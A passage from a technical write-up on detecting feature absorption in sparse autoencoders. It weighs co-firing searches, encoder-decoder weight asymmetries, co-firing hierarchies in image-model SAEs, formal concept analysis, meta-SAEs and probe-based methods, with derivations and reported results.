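This makes the search circular. Researchers need co-firing to identify the parent and child latents before they can check the pair for absorption, but absorption removes the co-firing. In the earlier two-feature example, the absorbed parent's latent fires on 20% of all inputs but never fires with the child's, which is well below chance. The pair therefore looks like two concepts that exclude each other, such as Monday and Tuesday.

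Partial absorption interferes less with the search because the parent's latent still fires, though weakly. Searching for latents that fire together therefore finds pairs with little or no absorption but misses the most heavily absorbed ones.

It also produces false pairs. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for time words such as "today" that fires weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looks like its child.

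### The trace in the weights

Absorption also changes the SAE's weights, which anyone can inspect without labels. Chanin and colleagues' proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty uses a family of weights in which the degree of absorption, δ, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other.

| | Encoder | Decoder |
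|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On the word "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The child's latent fires at 1 and the parent's at

(f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂, which is perfect for any δ.

Without absorption, each latent has the same direction in its encoder and its decoder. With absorption, the two come apart. For the parent's latent, the cosine similarity between them is

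f₁ · (f₁ − δf₂) / √(1 + δ²) = 1 / √(1 + δ²)

and the child's latent gives the same value. The two decoders, which were at right angles, now have a dot product of δ, or a cosine of δ / √(1 + δ²). But the parent's encoder stays at right angles to the child's decoder:

(f₁ − δf₂) · (f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

So the child's latent writes some of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent doesn't respond to what it writes.

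| δ | Parent's latent on "short" | P(parent's latent fires given child's) | Encoder–decoder cosine, either latent | Cosine between the decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The weights change steadily with δ, whereas co-firing disappears abruptly. Chanin and colleagues suggested that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, but warned that it could have other causes.

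#### Why the trace is only a lead

Two features that don't form a hierarchy can produce exactly the same weights as full absorption. Suppose their directions happen to have a cosine of 0.71, such as f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. To detect each feature without picking up the other, each encoder has to be at right angles to the other feature's decoder. The encoders then point along f₁ − f₂ and f₂, as they do under full absorption, but here both latents are correct. Inspecting the weights can't distinguish the two cases or show which latent is the parent.

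A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had explained the asymmetry in their own SAEs this way. The post's reply was that absorption would look the same.

Firing patterns help a little in detecting absorption, because two latents never fire together under full absorption, while latents for independent features sometimes do. But latents for Monday and Tuesday also never fire together, and their decoders overlap if both contain a "weekday" direction, so they can look like a case of absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that an SAE can reconstruct perfectly while two latents have identical decoder directions and unrelated firing patterns, or the reverse.

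A latent's encoder and decoder can also point in different directions without absorption, because the encoder has a constraint that the decoder doesn't. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes encoders as gates that must be orthogonal to typical activations, since a latent that responded to what all activations share would fire constantly.

Low cosines are therefore common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for a collection of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 0.94 for selected latents in Pythia-160m. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the Llama SAEs have the most absorption.

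#### How large the trace would be

The value of 0.71 assumes that the parent and child are equally strong. In the real example, the "short" latent's decoder had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe. If the probe points along the S feature and the encoder leaves out just that component, the latent's encoder–decoder cosine is

√(1 − 0.12²) ≈ 0.993

Nobody would notice this against a typical value of 0.8 or even 0.94.

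The parent's latent could show more, because its encoder has to subtract something for every word it skips. If *n* words each absorb the letter as "short" does, and their directions are at right angles to each other, the parent's cosine is about 1 / √(1 + 0.0146n), or 0.93 for 10 words and 0.64 for 100. A broad latent with many small gaps might therefore stand out within its own SAE, though a latent with many similar neighbours would too.

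#### Absorption without the trace

Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time and use the same weights to encode and decode, so the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions is exactly 1. Yet *Tree SAE* reports more absorption in them than in TopK SAEs. After the SAE selects the "short" latent and subtracts its contribution, too little of the S direction may remain for the S latent to be selected.

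Zhang and colleagues come closest to a test on ordinary SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They looked at tokens where a latent for only some of a letter's cases fired but the letter's own latent didn't, and asked why. A latent in a Top-K SAE fires only if its pre-activation (the encoder's output before the sparsity rule) is positive and among the K largest.

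If the encoder had subtracted the child completely, the parent's pre-activation would be around zero. At K = 20, it was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The parent latent responded to the token, but other latents outranked it, and it rarely came close to being in the top K. At K = 80 and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

The encoder directions of the two latents were also nearly at right angles, whereas the derivation predicts a cosine of −0.71 under full absorption. The predicted cosine is only about −0.12 for a child like "short", so this second result is less decisive. Together, the two results suggest that absorption in Top-K SAEs comes largely from competition between latents, which isn't visible in the encoder's weights.

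Searching for latents whose pre-activation is positive but too small for them to fire would give far too many candidates without some other way to narrow the list. If 2% of latents have a positive pre-activation on a typical token, that is about 1,300 latents in an SAE with 65,000, and only 20 of them fire.

### Hierarchies built from co-firing in image models

Grandien and colleagues evaluated hierarchies without labels, using SAEs trained on three models that process images: CLIP (which learns from images and their captions), DINOv2 (which learns from images alone), and Gemma 4 E2B. They compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents.

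To find the parents and children, they ran each SAE on 500,000 images and calculated a weighted form of the co-firing probability:

C(p, c) = (child's total activation on images where both fire) / (child's total activation on all images)

They drew a link from parent to child wherever this reached 0.9. They then removed very small groups, latents with hundreds of children, and links that only repeated a longer path. On another 500,000 images, they scored the pairs that remained:

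- **Implication** is the share of images with the child's latent active on which the parent's is active too.
- **Dominance** is the share of images with both active on which the parent's activation is at least as large as the child's.
- **Correlation** is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, over images where at least one child is active.

A low implication score means hard absorption, in which the parent's latent switches off. Low dominance and low correlation are meant to reveal what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent's latent stays on but weakens as the child's grows stronger. Soft absorption resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues produced in artificial data.

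The table summarises the results for CLIP.

| SAE type | Latents in the hierarchy | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | Sensible groups, but low dominance and correlation |
| EWG-SAE (fixed groups of latents with different sparsity penalties) | 974 | No better than TopK, and often slightly worse |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | More consistent firing, but mostly abstract latents |
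| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | More consistent still, and the only type with many latents below the second level |
| H-SAE (hierarchy built into the design) | 6,137 | Parents and children fire together by design, but their strengths correlate poorly and the children are no more specific |
| Matching Pursuit | 0 | No hierarchy found |

The trends were similar for the other two models. Both Matryoshka types reduced hard absorption but remained prone to the soft form.

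#### What the threshold removes

The implication score can't measure hard absorption in general, because when a parent's latent never fires with a child's, C(p, c) is 0 and the threshold excludes the pair from the hierarchy.

Suppose a parent has ten children, and its latent fires with six of them 97% of the time and never with the other four. The hierarchy contains only the six, so the average implication score is 0.97, whereas over all ten children it would be 0.58. If the SAE absorbed two more children completely, the score would stay at 0.97 and the hierarchy would shrink to four children.

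The Matching Pursuit result may be an extreme case. Grandien and colleagues attribute the empty hierarchy to how these SAEs avoid activating similar latents together. Even very low thresholds produced almost nothing. Because the hierarchy was empty, these SAEs received no absorption score, although they had done badly on first letters.

Grandien and colleagues describe the threshold as controlling for hard absorption, and they list the dependence on conditional activations as a limitation. Varying the threshold changed the size of the hierarchies and some scores but not the comparison between SAE types. This is reassuring about the pairs they found, but no positive threshold can recover a pair whose value is 0.

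#### How good the evidence for soft absorption is

Soft absorption is easier to study this way because the affected pairs pass the threshold. But the two scores can be low for other reasons.

Dominance compares the activations of two latents, which may be on different scales. The "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent does on other words. Even if the S latent fired at its usual strength on "short", the pair's dominance score would be 0. Some exceptions are also sensible, such as the racket described earlier.

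The correlation score avoids the problem of scale within a single pair, but it assumes that the two features grow stronger together. If their strengths vary independently, the correlation will be around zero even without absorption. In the derivation above, with the parent at strength s₁ and the child at s₂, the parent's latent fires at s₁ − δs₂, so it should weaken steadily as the child gets stronger. A clearly negative correlation would therefore be better evidence of absorption than a low one. Some groups had negative values, but the averages alone don't show how many of the low scores came from absorption.

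The hierarchies also include relations nobody would have thought to list. In CLIP, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables all fell under a latent for "pool", presumably because captions use the same word for all three. A benchmark built from human categories would never test whether the "pool" latent fails to activate on billiards tables.

### Gaps with a replacement, and gaps without one

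Zhang and colleagues could check their geometry results against known letters, so their study shows what an unlabelled search would have to look for. Using a probe and the 40% rule from SAEBench, they found that 22–32% of tokens were absorbed in the sparsest Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents. The rate was at most 2.4% in every Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in every ReLU SAE.

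The sparsest ReLU SAEs miss many of a letter's tokens without absorbing them, so a search for latents with large gaps would rank their latents near the top. Across all 36 SAEs, the share of tokens that the letter's latents missed had a correlation of just 0.15 with the absorption rate.

Zhang and colleagues then counted only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired. They considered a latent associated if the letter was at least five times as common among its tokens as in the whole vocabulary. The share of these misses had a correlation of 0.95 with the absorption rate, so checking for a replacement latent is much more informative than counting misses alone.

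Both counts need labels, because they depend on the tokens' first letters to identify what the latent missed. Even the count that doesn't use a probe requires knowing which tokens start with S.

#### What formal concept analysis recovers

To look for structure without labels, Zhang and colleagues used formal concept analysis (FCA), a mathematical method for ordering sets by what they contain. They treated each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires, and placed one latent under another if the second fired on at least 70% of the first one's tokens. Each latent's candidate parent was the latent above it that fired on the fewest tokens.

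A language model wrote a rule for each latent in a sample of pairs, and the rules were tested on new tokens to check whether the child latent's concept was a kind of the parent's.

| Share of tokens on which the candidate parent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN had a parent latent for news media. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the parent with an unrelated latent of the same size, no pair passed. Specific parents found this way are fairly trustworthy, but for 87% of children, even the smallest parent was too broad to mean much.

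The method didn't recover the absorbed pairs. Of 7,067 latents that absorbed a letter on at least three test tokens, it placed none under that letter's latent. This is partly by construction, because the method can place one latent under another only if the second fires on at least 70% of the tokens where the first fires.

About half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired didn't start with the letter. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is often an overlap between two of the model's concepts, rather than a child inside its parent. Their evidence concerns latents, though, and a latent might merge several narrower features that the model keeps separate. If they are right, a search limited to strict parent-child pairs would miss most cases, even if absorption left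 the co-firing intact.

Absorption was also spread across many latents. In a Top-K SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Finding any one of them would therefore close very little of the gap.

### Decomposing decoder directions

Under absorption, the child's decoder is a sum of two directions, so one could try to split decoders into their parts. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask did this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024). A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first rather than on the model's activations. Theirs reconstructed 49,152 decoder directions from a GPT-2 small SAE using 2,304 meta-latents, an average of four per direction.

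The latent for Einstein split into meta-latents for science, prominent figures, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We'd expect the last of these if the Einstein latent had absorbed a spelling feature. To confirm this, someone would have to find the SAE's own latent for words starting with a capital E and check whether it fails to activate on "Einstein".

The wide SAE may not have a general latent. Bussmann and colleagues found that many meta-latents had no close match (a cosine above 0.7) in the SAE they came from, though they often had one in an SAE with 3,072 latents. Without a general latent, no latent has a misleading gap, and the case is closer to splitting.

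The meta-SAE can't by itself tell splitting from absorption. One latent for the word "talk" became several in a wider SAE, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. All the latents that Bussmann and colleagues list contain the same meta-latent for talking. Each is recognisable as a detector of talking, so nobody would be misled about what it detects.

The method also assumes that the absorbed part is large enough to be worth a meta-latent. The capital-E component of the Einstein latent had a strength of 0.19, the weakest of the six. In the "short" latent, the S direction made up only 1.4% of the squared length. With about four meta-latents for each decoder direction, a meta-SAE would probably represent the meaning of "short" and leave out the S.

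Listing the nearest decoders in the same SAE works less well. The decoders closest to that of the Einstein latent included "physics", with a similarity of 0.50, and Edison, with 0.47. The Einstein latent could have absorbed "physics", but Edison is more like a sibling, and the similarities are almost the same.

### Comparing narrow and wide SAEs

Narrow SAEs tend to absorb less, so a narrow SAE could serve as a reference for a wide one trained on the same activations. A researcher would match each general latent in the narrow SAE to one in the wide SAE and list the inputs on which only the narrow SAE's latent fires. They would then check which other latents in the wide SAE fire on those inputs.

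Decoder directions work well for this matching, because in the derivation above the parent's decoder is f₁ whatever the degree of absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 in this way. Many latents in the larger SAE had a close match in the smaller one, but a long tail did not. The unmatched latents are candidates for absorption, although most of them probably represent something that the smaller SAE left out.

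An overall comparison of firing patterns would not be enough. In the two-feature example, a healthy parent's latent fires on 25% of inputs and a fully absorbed one on 20% of them. The cosine between their firing patterns is

0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.20) ≈ 0.89

which looks like a good match. One has to look at the individual inputs where the two disagree.

This approach assumes that the narrow latent is right when the narrow and wide latents disagree, but it may be wrong because narrow SAEs are more prone to feature hedging. A narrow latent that has mixed in a related feature could fire on inputs where the parent feature is absent. The wide latent would correctly stay inactive, but this would look like a gap. The approach also misses absorption when both SAEs absorb the same word, because neither latent fires and so the two agree.

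The wider SAE can sometimes be the better reference. In the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, the latent for the prefix "a" had large gaps at a width of 2,048 but not at 131,072. Comparing several widths would be safer than relying on two.

### Learning from a latent's own firings

Another option is to use the latent's own firings as labels. A researcher would train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the S latent fires, then look for tokens where the probe assigns a high probability to the latent firing but it does not fire. *Tree SAE* trains probes of this kind, but uses them to check whether a suspected parent and child share a direction.

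A linear probe trained to predict when a latent fires may fail to reveal the latent's misses. A latent in a ReLU SAE fires when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold, and a linear probe uses the same kind of rule. Given enough data, the probe can learn to copy the encoder exactly, including its gaps, leaving no confident misses to find.

One way around this is to train the probe only on inputs where the suspected child latent does not fire. For the S latent, the researcher would remove every input on which the "short" latent fires. In the two-feature example, the remaining inputs contain either f₁ or nothing, so the probe learns f₁. The probe then gives "short" the same score as "snake", which shows that the S latent failed to fire on "short" when it should have.

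This method can produce a new kind of false alarm. A probe trained on the firings of a "dog" latent, with no wolves in the data, may well classify wolves as dogs with high confidence. The latent would be correct not to fire on wolves, but the result would look just like absorption. One could also check whether the "wolf" latent's decoder contains the "dog" direction, but it probably does, because the two animals have so much in common.

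Testing every pair would also take too long, because an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 256 million ordered pairs and each would need its own probe. Researchers could first use decoder overlap or a meta-SAE to narrow these to a shortlist.

A commenter on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* suggested a version that needs no training, which compares the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder with those that score highest along its decoder. The S latent's decoder is f₁, which scores 1 on both "short" and "snake", while its encoder scores 0 on "short". The comparison can mislead for the "short" latent, though. That latent's decoder, scaled to length 1, scores 1.41 on "short" and 0.71 on "snake", so "snake" may look like a word that the latent missed.

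Whichever method produces the shortlist, a person still has to decide whether each suspected child belongs to the parent, but this is much easier than listing the children in advance. For example, few people would think to test a spelling latent on the word "short", but they can easily see that it starts with S once it is on the shortlist.

We don't yet know how much of a shortlist would be right, but the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could help to answer this. Researchers could hide the hierarchy, run each method on the same SAEs, and count how many of the truly absorbed pairs it finds and how many pairs it flags wrongly.
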